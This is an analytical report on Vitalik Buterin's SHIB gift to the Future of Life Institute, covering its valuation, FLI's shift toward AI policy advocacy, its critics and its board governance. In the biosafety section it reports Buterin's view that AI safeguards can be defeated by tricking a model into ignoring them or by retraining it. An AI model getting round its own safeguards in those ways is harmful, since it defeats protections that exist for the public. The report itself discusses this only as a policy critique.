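The creators of Shiba Inu (SHIB), a coin that began as an internet joke, gave Buterin the cryptocurrency he later donated to FLI. They sent him half of the supply so that they could advertise that he owned it. The price soared, and his coins were soon worth more than $1 billion on paper. According to CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s Push on AI Safety*, he expected the bubble to burst and hurried to get rid of the coins. He exchanged some for ether, Ethereum's own currency, and gave that to various causes. He then split the remaining coins equally between FLI and CryptoRelief, a medical relief effort in India.

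A timeline on the EA Forum, *how effective altruists influenced vitalik buterin to donate*, lists several gifts from May 2021, including 13,292 ether for the charity evaluator GiveWell. It values CryptoRelief's coins at $1 billion, about 50% more than the $665.8 million FLI recorded for its share. If the two shares were equal, the difference shows how rough these paper values were.

Buterin assumed that FLI could cash out only $10 million to $25 million of its coins, because so few people were trading SHIB. By his account, FLI got about $500 million, at least 20 times as much. That figure fits FLI's 2021 tax return. The gift's recorded value minus that year's loss on sales is about $542 million, or about $420 million if the "other assets" that FLI still held in December were unsold coins.

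Buterin meant to give perhaps $25 million, enough to cover FLI's 2024 spending for about 17 months, and did not intend to put half a billion dollars under the control of five people. Someone who knowingly gives $500 million has good reason to ask who controls the charity, and perhaps to pay in installments, but Buterin had much less reason to ask.

### What he objects to

Before the gift, FLI showed Buterin a plan that covered biological, nuclear and AI risks, work for peace, and "pro-epistemics", meaning help for people trying to work out what is true. He says FLI has since turned to large-scale political and cultural action on AI. According to him, FLI says it changed because artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at most intellectual work, has become a more pressing concern since 2021, and because it wants to counter the lobbying budgets of large AI companies.

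FLI leaders Tegmark and Aguirre made a similar case in the letter that opens the institute's 2024 annual report. They wrote that faster AI development had "validated our warnings about the inadequacy of voluntary industry commitments", and described the European Union's AI Act as a milestone that FLI had helped to shape. If companies will not restrain themselves and advocacy can produce binding law, spending more on advocacy is a reasonable use of the money.

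Buterin is not convinced, and worries that big pools of money behind coordinated political action can cause a backlash or solve problems in a way that is "both authoritarian and fragile", even if nobody intends it. His main example is biosafety. He says FLI's main approach has been to put safeguards into AI models and biological synthesis machines so that they refuse to make dangerous things. He considers this weak because people can trick a model into ignoring its safeguards or retrain it to remove them. The fullest quotations are in Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin’s SHIB Gift Backfires?*.

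He then predicted that supporters of such a strategy could escalate, first by trying to ban open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify, and then by helping one "good-guy" company dominate the world. He wrote that such approaches "make the rest of the world your enemy".

Other criticism of FLI lends some support to the first of these steps. InfluenceWatch cites critics who say that FLI's proposed limits on open-source models would protect the largest companies from smaller competitors. The second step is not FLI's policy, since FLI wants a ban on superintelligence that would bind every company, and it refuses donations from Anthropic, an obvious candidate for the "good-guy" role. Buterin is predicting where this kind of politics leads, and other people may well hold the view he fears. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* describes a later essay,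 from around December 2026, in which he argued against a plan for a supposedly safe company to seek a decisive lead. He was answering the blogger Scott Alexander, not FLI.

FLI's spending and staffing partly support his claim of a change in direction. Its reported lobbying more than quadrupled between 2021 and 2024, its marketing costs tripled in 2025, and more than half its staff work on policy. But FLI was already paying for advocacy on the AI Act in 2021, so the change is in scale. It also hasn't dropped the rest of the plan. In 2024 it funded studies of nuclear war, and its earlier grants to Tegmark's Improve the News Foundation fit the "pro-epistemics" part. Grants made up 58% of its spending in 2025, but without the recipients' names, it's hard to say how much of that paid for politics.

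Buterin also promotes a strategy of his own, which favors technology that helps society defend itself. He recently put about $40 million into secure hardware and related systems. Despite his disagreement with FLI, he praised the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which FLI supported, as a "very good philosophical path forward".

### What an unconditional gift leaves a donor able to do

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) calls Buterin's gift "large and unconditional", and he seems to accept that description. According to EtherWorld's *Vitalik Addresses Online Claims About His FLI Donation*, he said that donating neither means he endorses all of FLI's policies nor entitles him to help decide them. He posted his statement because people kept linking him to those policies.

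When a donor makes an outright gift, the charity owns the money and must spend it on charitable purposes, but its board can change strategy within those purposes. The plan FLI showed Buterin would have bound the board only if the two sides had made it a term of the gift. He therefore can't take the money back over his dislike of FLI's campaigns, or insist that FLI do more work on biosafety.

Like anyone else, he can still criticize FLI in public, refuse to give again, or report suspected misuse to the authorities. Refusing to give again would have little effect because Lightcone now provides nearly all of FLI's income. Public criticism is probably his strongest option, since it may influence other donors and the politicians FLI wants to persuade.

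Buterin could have kept more control over his 2021 gift by restricting it to particular programs or paying it through a donor-advised fund, where he would have advised on each grant. But working out terms takes time, and he was trying to give the coins away before they lost their value.

Unlike Buterin, Tallinn has had a vote on FLI's board since 2014, though his known donations to FLI are tiny next to Buterin's. Formal power at FLI comes from a board seat, not from the size of a gift. This should reassure people who fear that rich donors will steer a charity, but not those who fear that the founders answer to nobody.

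### How the press has covered the money

Some headlines went further than Buterin did. TodayOnChain's *Shiba Inu's shib created a $1 billion AI policy war chest*, a summary of an article from the cryptocurrency news site CoinDesk, adds in its headline that he "regrets it", but he is quoted expressing worry, not regret. FLI also never had $1 billion, which seems to be the paper value of Buterin's SHIB before he sold or gave any away.

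Bitcoinist did raise governance, calling oversight of such gifts "still immature" and predicting that donors would demand clearer reporting. The point is sensible, but the site did not base it on any FLI document, and it was writing for traders, who worry that charities will push down prices by selling donated coins.

The general press noticed the gift late. InfluenceWatch cites a March 2024 Politico article by Brendan Bordelon, "The little-known AI group that got $660 million". The article appeared nearly three years after the gift and more than a year after most of the money had left FLI's accounts.

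VICE World News reported that FLI offered $100,000 to a foundation set up by a far-right Swedish media outlet, later withdrew the offer, and blamed a vetting failure for having made it. Nitasha Tiku of The Washington Post investigated how FLI and similar groups work with online influencers to spread warnings about superintelligence, according to *Inside the Doomer Industrial Complex* in TWiST Ticker, a newsletter for people interested in startups. FLI's accounts do not show how much of its marketing budget, if any, went to influencers.

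### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

The newsletter took its title from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. In November 2025 he claimed that a network of billionaires had spent $1 billion to manufacture public distrust of AI. Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, traced his claim to Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who studies technology and culture and criticizes warnings about AI catastrophe. Weiss-Blatt has mapped hundreds of groups that want strict regulation or a halt to advanced AI, and says much of their money comes from a few donors. Those she names include Tallinn, Buterin, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

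FLI accounts for a large part of Weiss-Blatt's total. In a post preserved in *Test Information Space*, an online collection of bookmarks, she explained that two earlier estimates, of $500 million and $883 million, had left out FLI's $665 million. She therefore raised them to about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion.

Adding the gift at its recorded value overstates what FLI could spend. The table shows, in millions of dollars, how much that choice changes the totals.

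| How to count Buterin's gift to FLI | Lower estimate | Higher estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it out | 500 | 883 |
| Value when FLI received it ($665.8 million) | 1,166 | 1,549 |
| Cash that FLI raised, according to Buterin (about $500 million) | 1,000 | 1,383 |
| Value minus FLI's losses in 2021 and 2022 (about $392 million) | 892 | 1,275 |

The total remains around $1 billion after each of these corrections except leaving the gift out of the lower estimate. But it includes at least $184.3 million that FLI and its affiliates had not spent by the end of 2022.

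Weiss-Blatt also concludes that this is a "top down" movement, not a grassroots one. In one sense that is true of FLI, which has no members who could vote out its leaders. But that does not mean the donors give the orders. Four months after Sacks made his claim, Buterin, one of the donors she names, publicly objected to what FLI was doing.

The evidence that this money created public distrust is weak. Sacks pointed to polls in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in so many ways that the gap is poor evidence about American charities. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes in support of effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not the dangers the billionaires talk about. He also argued that a risk is no less serious because some rich people believe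 in it.

Both sides had interests at stake. Sacks has long favored light regulation and has a venture capital firm, Craft Ventures. A spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, Moskovitz's grantmaking organization, defended its work as nonpartisan, but Weiss-Blatt had named it as by far the largest funder. Neither reply addressed how FLI is run.

### The Bull Moose Project and its critics

The Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, made a broader accusation in 2026. In *The $43 Billion Machine*, its president, Aiden Buzzetti, describes a network of donors and people connected with Anthropic who pay for left-of-center causes. He lists FLI among the "front groups, captive think tanks, and fiscal sponsors" that he says disguise what donors want.

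Donors have only pledged most of the $43 billion. The group counts $37.8 billion in pledges, about 86% of the total, and $5.9 billion that donors have paid out. The Bull Moose Project's press release says that the groups have spent $6 billion "totally in support of Democrats and left-wing causes", but its own summary lists $611 million in political giving, about a tenth of that sum. The rest includes $3.9 billion in grants from Moskovitz's organization, now called Coefficient Giving, which also funds work such as global health.

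FLI fits poorly into this picture. The main funders in the summary are Moskovitz, Bankman-Fried, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings. FLI got nearly all its money from Buterin, and from 2023 to 2025 donors other than its affiliates gave it only about $750,000. Other donors may have supported FLF, but FLI's own accounts make a large hidden funder unlikely. The press release also describes the groups as "Backed by Anthropic", but FLI says it refuses Anthropic's money. Tallinn's shares in Anthropic do connect FLI to the company, but they don't mean that Anthropic funds FLI.

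The New York Post introduced another confusion. Its reporter Lydia Moynihan, in a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, lists FLI alongside political candidates among the recipients of the $611 million. But the Bull Moose Project uses that figure for political giving, nearly all of it to Democrats, and FLI, as a 501(c)(3) charity, may not support candidates.

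Pixel Envy, a Canadian technology blog, answered the Post mainly by examining the critics' connections. The Bull Moose Project shares an address with the Conservative Partnership Institute, an organization overseen by Trump's former chief of staff, and has financial ties to it. The Post quoted the head of Build American AI, an advocacy group, without mentioning who funds the group. It belongs to Leading the Future, a political fund whose contributors include OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Build American AI has offered influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video that presents China's progress in AI as a threat.

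These ties might give the critics a reason to discredit groups that favor regulation, but they don't show that the figures are wrong. The blog also notes that Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, a group on the other side of the fight, which it describes as a struggle between companies over who writes the rules. FLI doesn't fit neatly into either camp because it wants to stop both OpenAI and Anthropic from building superintelligence.

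### Critics who think FLI is too close to industry

Other people accuse FLI of serving the technology companies. InfluenceWatch cites scientists who say that FLI distracts from present harms such as job losses, and that the companies' power over governments is the real danger. It also cites Émile Torres, a philosopher who places FLI among groups that hope to use AI to remake humanity and spread through space. In Torres's account, FLI shares that goal but fears what could go wrong on the way. (InfluenceWatch is itself a project of the Capital Research Center, a conservative group that investigates nonprofits, though these particular critics are not conservatives.)

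Much of this dispute is about values and priorities, which financial records cannot settle. Criticism of Tallinn's ties to Anthropic is more concrete. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an essay on Substack, describes Tallinn as an observer on Anthropic's board. An observer can usually attend meetings but not vote. The essay criticizes SaferAI, which rates AI companies' safety and gets most of its money from Tallinn. It compares the arrangement to an early investor in a drug company paying for the institute that evaluates the drug. It argues that "the arrangement is the problem, not the output", so such a tie should be disclosed even if the evaluations are harsh.

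The same argument can be made about FLI, although the essay does not make it. FLI also grades AI companies, including Anthropic, in its AI Safety Index, and Tallinn helps govern FLI. FLI differs from SaferAI in that it leaves the grading to outside experts, it publishes its conflict policy, and Tallinn is no longer an important source of its money. No source shows that he has influenced a grade. FLI could address most of the concern by disclosing his investment in Anthropic wherever it publishes the company's grade and saying whether he has any role in the index.

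### Criticism of the founders' control

There is little explicit criticism of the founders' control. InfluenceWatch's section on controversies doesn't mention the board or the marriage. Neither does the Bull Moose Project's summary, although the project was looking for ways to attack groups like FLI. Buterin's quoted objections are to FLI's campaigns, and would apply equally if the board members had no ties to each other.

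One reason may be that the relevant facts are scattered across several charities' filings. Another may be that FLI's opponents care more about its policies than its governance. Replacing two founders with outsiders would not satisfy someone who thinks a ban on superintelligence would let China dominate the future.

Few people seem to have examined the arrangement, so the lack of criticism is only weak evidence that it works well. It is not evidence of wrongdoing either. A critic could reasonably argue that the marriage, the founders' power to choose their own successors and the overlapping boards leave too few people able to say no. Claiming that the founders have abused their position would require evidence such as an unfair contract or a grant that benefited a director, and these sources contain no such evidence.

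### The case for founder control

FLI does not seem to have published a defense of its board's composition. The closest it comes is saying that Buterin's gift brings stability and independence, which is an argument for having an endowment rather than for the board's composition. Someone could still make a decent case for the founders from FLI's record.

Founders who cannot be voted out can keep a charity to its purpose when fashions or funders change. All five of FLI's founders have stayed since 2014, and it has worked on extreme risks from technology throughout. But they also made the change of strategy that Buterin objects to. Founder control leaves the founders to decide how to pursue the mission, and their decisions may differ from the plan a donor saw.

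A small group that has worked together for years can also act fast, which may have been worth hundreds of millions of dollars to FLI in 2021. FLI received a very volatile asset and sold it for about three quarters of its recorded value, when the donor had expected less than 4%. A large board with slow procedures might have sold too late. But a board can delegate a sale to a few people, so FLI could have moved quickly without keeping all five votes among its founders.

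Independence from industry is the strongest of the three arguments. No AI company can buy a vote at FLI, and even a donor of $665.8 million has no say in its policies. This matters because FLI wants to restrain some of the richest companies in the world. But the board's independence also depends on its members, and one of them owns a large stake in Anthropic. FLI could add directors with no ties to AI companies or the founders and still give no company or donor a vote.

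## How the structure compares with law, governance standards and research on boards

Federal tax law allows five founders, two of them married to each other, to run a public charity and choose their own successors. Published governance standards are stricter, and FLI falls well short of them on independent directors. Nobody can enforce those standards, though, so regulators can act on FLI only under the law.

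### Who can act against FLI

| Who | What they can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| IRS | Examine returns, tax insiders who take too much, revoke the tax exemption | It examines few charities, and secrecy rules generally stop it from discussing them |
| State attorneys general | Investigate, sue directors, ask a court to remove them or recover money | The group's charities are in several states |
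| Auditors | Withhold a clean opinion from accounts that are materially wrong | They do not judge whether a grant was wise |
| Lobbying registers | Require disclosure of lobbying and some funding | They have no say over the board |
| Donors | Stop giving | FLI hardly depends on outside donors |
| Staff | Report wrongdoing to regulators or the press | The board controls their employer |
| Press | Publish what it finds | It cannot demand private documents |

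The attorneys general have the broadest power over the board because they represent the public's interest in charitable assets. But FLI incorporated in Pennsylvania, FLF in California and Lightcone in Nevada. An attorney general tracing Buterin's gift would need records from all three, and perhaps from Geneva.

California's attorney general may be the best placed, since FLF is a California charity and FLI keeps its books there. Unlike federal tax law, California law also limits the share of a charity's directors who can be paid for other work. In a public benefit corporation, the usual form for a charity in California, at most 49% of the directors may be people the corporation has paid for other work in the past 12 months, or their close relatives. FLI would have broken this rule in 2022 if it had incorporated in California, because it paid three of its five directors that year.

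The rule probably applies to FLF. FLF reported paying none of its four directors in 2022, so it would have complied then. If FLF itself later paid Tegmark and still had the same four directors, he and Chita-Tegmark would make up 50% of the board, just over the limit. It's not known whether either condition held, and one more unpaid director would have brought their share below the limit.

California also requires charities with revenue of $2 million or more to have an audit and let the public see it. FLF received $25 million in 2022, so anyone should be able to get its audited accounts for that year. The state's charity registry has many filings online, so it is the obvious place to look for the later FLF returns that are missing from the databases.

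### The federal tax on excessive pay

The IRS can revoke a charity's exemption if insiders take its money for themselves, but that also hurts the people the charity serves. In 1996 Congress added a smaller penalty that falls on the insiders. The Congressional Research Service's *The Prohibitions on Private Inurement & Benefit by Tax-Exempt Organizations* (2026) explains that this penalty applies when an insider receives more from a public charity than the charity gets in return. The difference is called an *excess benefit*. Insiders here include people with substantial influence over the charity, their relatives and some businesses they control.

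Suppose a charity pays a director $500,000 for work worth $400,000. The excess benefit is $100,000, and the taxes are:

- $25,000 (25%) from the director who received the money
- another $200,000 (200%) from the same director if he or she doesn't correct the transaction in time
- $10,000 (10%) from managers who knowingly approved the payment, unless they had reasonable cause and did not act willfully

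The tax on managers is capped at $20,000 per transaction, which it reaches once the excess is $200,000. That is a weak deterrent for a board that gave away $372.7 million in one year. The tax on the recipient has no cap.

The IRS presumes that a charity's pay is reasonable if people without a conflict of interest approved it in advance, relied on suitable data about comparable jobs and documented their reasons. The IRS can overcome the presumption only with evidence of its own.

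FLI's procedure for setting Aguirre's pay looks designed to meet this test, but only the minutes could show whether the independent subcommittee decided in advance and recorded its reasons. Whichever affiliate paid Tegmark in 2024 would need separate approval from people without a conflict of interest.

None of this suggests that either salary was too high. A separate 21% tax applies to pay above $1 million, including pay from related organizations, and both men earned far less than that in 2024.

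The excess-benefit tax also has little to do with the largest decisions FLI's board has made. FLI's $162.6 million grant to Lightcone went from one charity to another, so it would not normally create an excess benefit unless a person gained from it, even though the same people sat on both boards. The law is mainly meant to stop insiders from enriching themselves, and it does much less to limit a small group that keeps control of charitable money without taking any.

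### Stricter rules for supporting organizations

FLI's present tax status subjects it to additional rules that Congress passed in 2006. If a supporting organization pays a *substantial contributor*, roughly someone who has given more than $5,000 and more than 2% of its contributions, the whole payment is an excess benefit, even if the person did the work at a fair price. The same applies to payments to the donor's family and businesses the donor controls. Even reimbursing the donor's expenses counts, according to the Council on Foundations' *Changes in Intermediate Sanctions for Supporting Organizations (Types I, II and III)*.

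Buterin clearly counts as a substantial contributor to FLI. Tallinn may count too, depending on how much he gave and when. FLI's lawyers would presumably have warned it against hiring Tallinn, which makes it a little more likely that the unnamed director who received $333,185 in consulting fees in 2025 was Tegmark.

The full amount of a loan to an insider also counts as an excess benefit, with some exceptions for loans to other organizations. Civic Intelligence's copy of FLI's 2024 return shows that FLI answered no to the questions about payments to substantial contributors and loans of this kind. The money that Tegmark's Beneficial AI Foundation owed FLI at the end of 2025 probably falls outside the rule, because the foundation is a charity and the debt seems to come from shared costs.

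These rules make it risky for FLI to reward its donors, which is useful protection. They don't require it to have any independent directors.

### Does the IRS require an independent board?

In its 2008 guidance, *Governance and Related Topics*, the IRS warns that a very small board may not represent a broad public interest or have the skills it needs. It also says that a board of any size should include independent members, and that employees or people with family or business ties should not dominate it. FLI's five-member board has two independent members, but the other three directors can outvote them.

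This is advice, not law, but the distinction has been less clear in practice. *Governance*, a chapter in a legal treatise, describes private rulings in which the IRS treated a small board, or one dominated by relatives, as a private benefit in itself. Many of those boards consisted entirely of relatives. *EO Determinations CPE-Governance* (2009), an IRS training text, lists a complaint that staff reviewing applications sometimes insisted on an independent board or a particular board size.

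Private rulings apply only to the organizations that received them, and FLI's case is milder than the ones they describe. Two of its five directors are a married couple, and no other directors are known to be related. Lightcone is closer to the boards in those rulings, since the couple held two of its four seats in 2022. Yet Lightcone reported that the IRS had confirmed its tax status in writing. If its application listed the same four directors, the IRS accepted a board on which a married couple held half the seats.

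### FLI's score against voluntary standards

Independent Sector, a membership body for American charities and foundations, publishes 33 principles for running a charity in *Principles for Good Governance and Ethical Practice* (2026), a repost of its 2015 text. Some restate legal duties, but those on board composition are advice. The table compares FLI with the most relevant principles.

| Principle | FLI | Result |
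|---|---|---|
| At least five directors, except at very small charities | Five | Met |
| Usually at least two thirds of directors independent | Two of five in 2024 | Not met |
| Chief executive, chair and treasurer are three different people | Aguirre is chief executive and apparently treasurer | Probably not met |
| A policy on length of terms and number of consecutive terms | No published policy; same five directors since 2014 | Unclear |
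| Procedures for managing conflicts of interest | Written policy and yearly disclosures | Met |
| Yearly audit or review by an independent expert | Audited accounts | Met |
| No loans to directors | None reported for 2024 | Met |
| Governance and finances widely available to the public | Much is public, but not the bylaws or the endowment's size | Partly met |
| Gifts used as the donor intended | Buterin dislikes the strategy, but his gift was unconditional | Arguable |

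The BBB Wise Giving Alliance evaluates charities for donors against 20 standards. The next table uses its detailed rules for applying them, published in *BBB Standards for Charity Accountability*.

| Standard | FLI | Result |
|---|---|---|
| At least five voting directors | Five | Met |
| On a board this size, at most one director whom the charity pays, counting relatives of paid people | Three in 2022 and 2023, one in 2024, probably three in 2025 | Not met in most years |
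| No paid chair or treasurer | Tegmark is chair and Aguirre apparently treasurer | Probably not met |
| Audited accounts if income exceeds $1 million | Yes | Met |
| At least 65% of spending on programs | 91% in 2024 | Met |
| Unrestricted reserves of no more than three years' spending | About five weeks' spending at the end of 2025 | Met |
| Accurate expense reporting, which a claim of zero fundraising costs will usually fail | $0 reported in 2024 | Questionable |
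| Latest tax return available online, if the website asks for donations | FLI links to it | Met |

FLI does well on audits, paperwork and spending. Nearly all its clear failures concern who sits on the board and who gets paid.

### Where the scores need explaining

Whether FLI met the Alliance's limit of one paid director in 2024 depends on which organization paid its two leaders, who together received almost $1 million. FLI paid Aguirre, and a related organization paid Tegmark. The Alliance counts an affiliate's paid staff as paid directors only if accounting rules require the two organizations to publish combined accounts. FLI and its affiliates report separately, so neither Tegmark nor his wife would count, and FLI would meet the limit.

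There is no evidence that the group moved Tegmark's salary to improve a score. Moving a salary to an affiliate is less likely to satisfy Independent Sector's definition, which also excludes directors who benefit financially from the charity "directly or indirectly". Tegmark would fail that test if FLI's payments to an affiliate covered his salary.

BBB Wise Giving Alliance wants a voting director, not a staff member, to oversee the finances. If Aguirre is still treasurer, as FLI's entry in the German lobby register indicated in June 2026, the person who runs FLI is also the director responsible for checking its spending. If Chita-Tegmark has taken the job back, three different people hold the three offices and FLI meets Independent Sector's principle, although two of them are married to each other. FLI would still fail the Alliance's rule if it pays her husband, because she would count as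 paid too.

FLI came closer to meeting the Alliance's standard on reserves when it gave its money away. At the end of 2021 it had $537.1 million, or 33 times that year's spending, while the Alliance's limit is three times annual spending. A charity can exceed the limit if it explains its reserves to donors, but FLI no longer needs this exception. Most of the known savings now belong to Lightcone, so they aren't counted when FLI is assessed alone. At the end of 2025, FLI, FLF and Lightcone together had enough to cover roughly two to three and a half years of FLI's spending, so they may have been within the limit even as a group.

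FLI's report of zero fundraising costs is a minor matter. It raised only $86,620 from outsiders in 2024 and may have spent almost nothing to get it. But the Alliance looks more closely when a charity reports no fundraising costs because affiliates bring in its money. It may then ask for combined accounts, which would be far more informative than a fundraising figure.

Buterin's complaint is the hardest to assess. Independent Sector says charities must use gifts for purposes consistent with the donor's intent, including any purposes they described when asking for the money. The plan FLI showed him included AI, and he attached no conditions, so FLI seems to have kept to the broad purpose while changing the method. A charity following the principle generously would have consulted him before making that change.

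FLI would have to make large changes to fix its scores on independence. If its three non-independent directors all stayed, it would need four new independent directors to reach two thirds, or six of nine. To meet the Alliance's 10% limit in a year when all three counted as paid, it would need a board of 30. It would be much easier for paid staff to give up their votes.

Lightcone's board compares less well with the standards than FLI's does, and it matters more because Lightcone holds the investments. In 2022 Lightcone had four directors, one fewer than both standards recommend, and counted only one of them as independent. FLF also had four directors that year. These boards may have grown since.

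FLI could fairly reply that the Alliance wrote its standards to protect ordinary donors, who provided only about 0.4% of FLI's income in 2024. That is a good reason not to worry about the fundraising line, but it doesn't justify having few independent directors, because a charity that doesn't need ordinary donors has one less group who can object. Both sets of standards may also change. The BBB Wise Giving Alliance's *BBB Charity Standards Revision Project* aims for a more streamlined version, and Independent Sector has set up panels on advocacy, independence and AI, according to its *Principles for Good Governance*.

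### What research on boards can tell us

Research provides some support for this advice, though much of it is correlational. Francie Ostrower (2007), in *Nonprofit Governance in the United States*, surveyed more than 5,000 nonprofits for the Urban Institute. Boards with a voting chief executive tended to be less active in several areas, including financial oversight. About a fifth of the nonprofits, and about two fifths of the largest, had bought or rented goods or services from a director or a director's company in the previous two years. A consulting fee to a director therefore does not make FLI unusual.

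Erica Harris, Christine Petrovits and Michelle Yetman have studied charities using their governance answers on Form 990. In *The Effect of Nonprofit Governance on Donations* (2015), they studied more than 10,000 charities and found that those reporting better governance tended to receive more donations. In *Why Bad Things Happen to Good Organizations* (2017), they found that charities with audits were less likely to have reported theft or other serious misuse of assets. FLI has audits, and it reported no such misuse in 2024.

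It is hard to judge FLI from these patterns. A careful founder may both hire auditors and monitor spending closely, in which case good results attributed to the audit would come from the founder's habits. Governance and donations may be linked because donors reward good governance, or because charities improve their governance once they can afford lawyers. That link can hardly matter to FLI, which gets almost all its money from one affiliate.

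Even if a weak board greatly increased the risk of serious misuse of funds, knowing that a charity had one would tell you little about whether anyone had stolen from it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a weak board doubles the chance of serious misuse from 0.5% to 1% a year. Every charity would then have a good reason to improve its board, but 99 out of 100 charities with weak boards would still have no serious misuse in a given year.

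The studies also measure theft and donations more easily than judgment, which tax returns don't record. The larger worry about FLI is that five people who have worked together since 2014 could make an expensive strategic mistake with nobody there to argue against it.

### A couple who control more money under stricter rules

Good Ventures is a useful comparison because a married couple, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, fund and control it. They held two of its three board seats, according to the Good Ventures Foundation's *Return of Private Foundation* for the year to June 2023. It does worse than FLI on the standards' measure of board size, but as a private foundation it faces rules that don't apply to FLI or Lightcone.

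| | Good Ventures, year to June 2023 | FLI, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Couple's share of votes | Two of three | Two of five |
| Directors' pay | None | $513,622 to Aguirre; $457,840 to Tegmark from a related organization |
| Assets at the end of the year | $5.86 billion | $6.3 million |
| Who keeps the books | An outside firm | Aguirre |
| Minimum payout | About 5% of investment assets a year | None |
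| Large donors' names | Public | Private on the US return |
| Lobbying | None reported | $401,201 |

Good Ventures owed $25.8 million in tax on its investment income that year. It spent $337.7 million on charitable purposes, nearly 6% of its year-end assets, and reported no payout left over from earlier years. It also had to answer questions about dealings with insiders, and answered no to all of them, including whether it had paid them.

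Private foundations face stricter rules than FLI on dealings with insiders. They generally can't buy from, sell to or lend to insiders, even on terms that favor the foundation. The Congressional Research Service puts the first tax on the insider at 10% of the whole amount involved, not just the excess over fair value. Reasonable pay is an exception, so Aguirre and Tegmark could still have earned their salaries if FLI had been a private foundation.

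The payout rule might not have changed much for Lightcone, which paid out far more than 5% in 2025, although a foundation faces limits on counting grants to charities its own insiders control toward the payout. The disclosure rules would have had more effect, because Lightcone would have had to name FLI as its donor and attach a statement about the $10 million it put into a donor-advised fund. Good Ventures Foundation reported no payments into such funds.

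Private foundation status would hurt FLI most in its lobbying. Private foundations are taxed on money they spend trying to influence legislation, with some exceptions, whereas FLI may spend up to $1 million a year on lobbying. Because FLI wants new laws on AI, it has an obvious reason to remain a public charity, apart from any wish for privacy.

Tuna and Moskovitz decide how to use a fortune they gave away themselves, whereas FLI's founders control money from someone else, who did not expect to give them nearly so much and now objects to their strategy. The tax categories don't capture this difference. It makes the case for outside directors stronger at FLI than at Good Ventures, although the law puts the stricter rules on Good Ventures.
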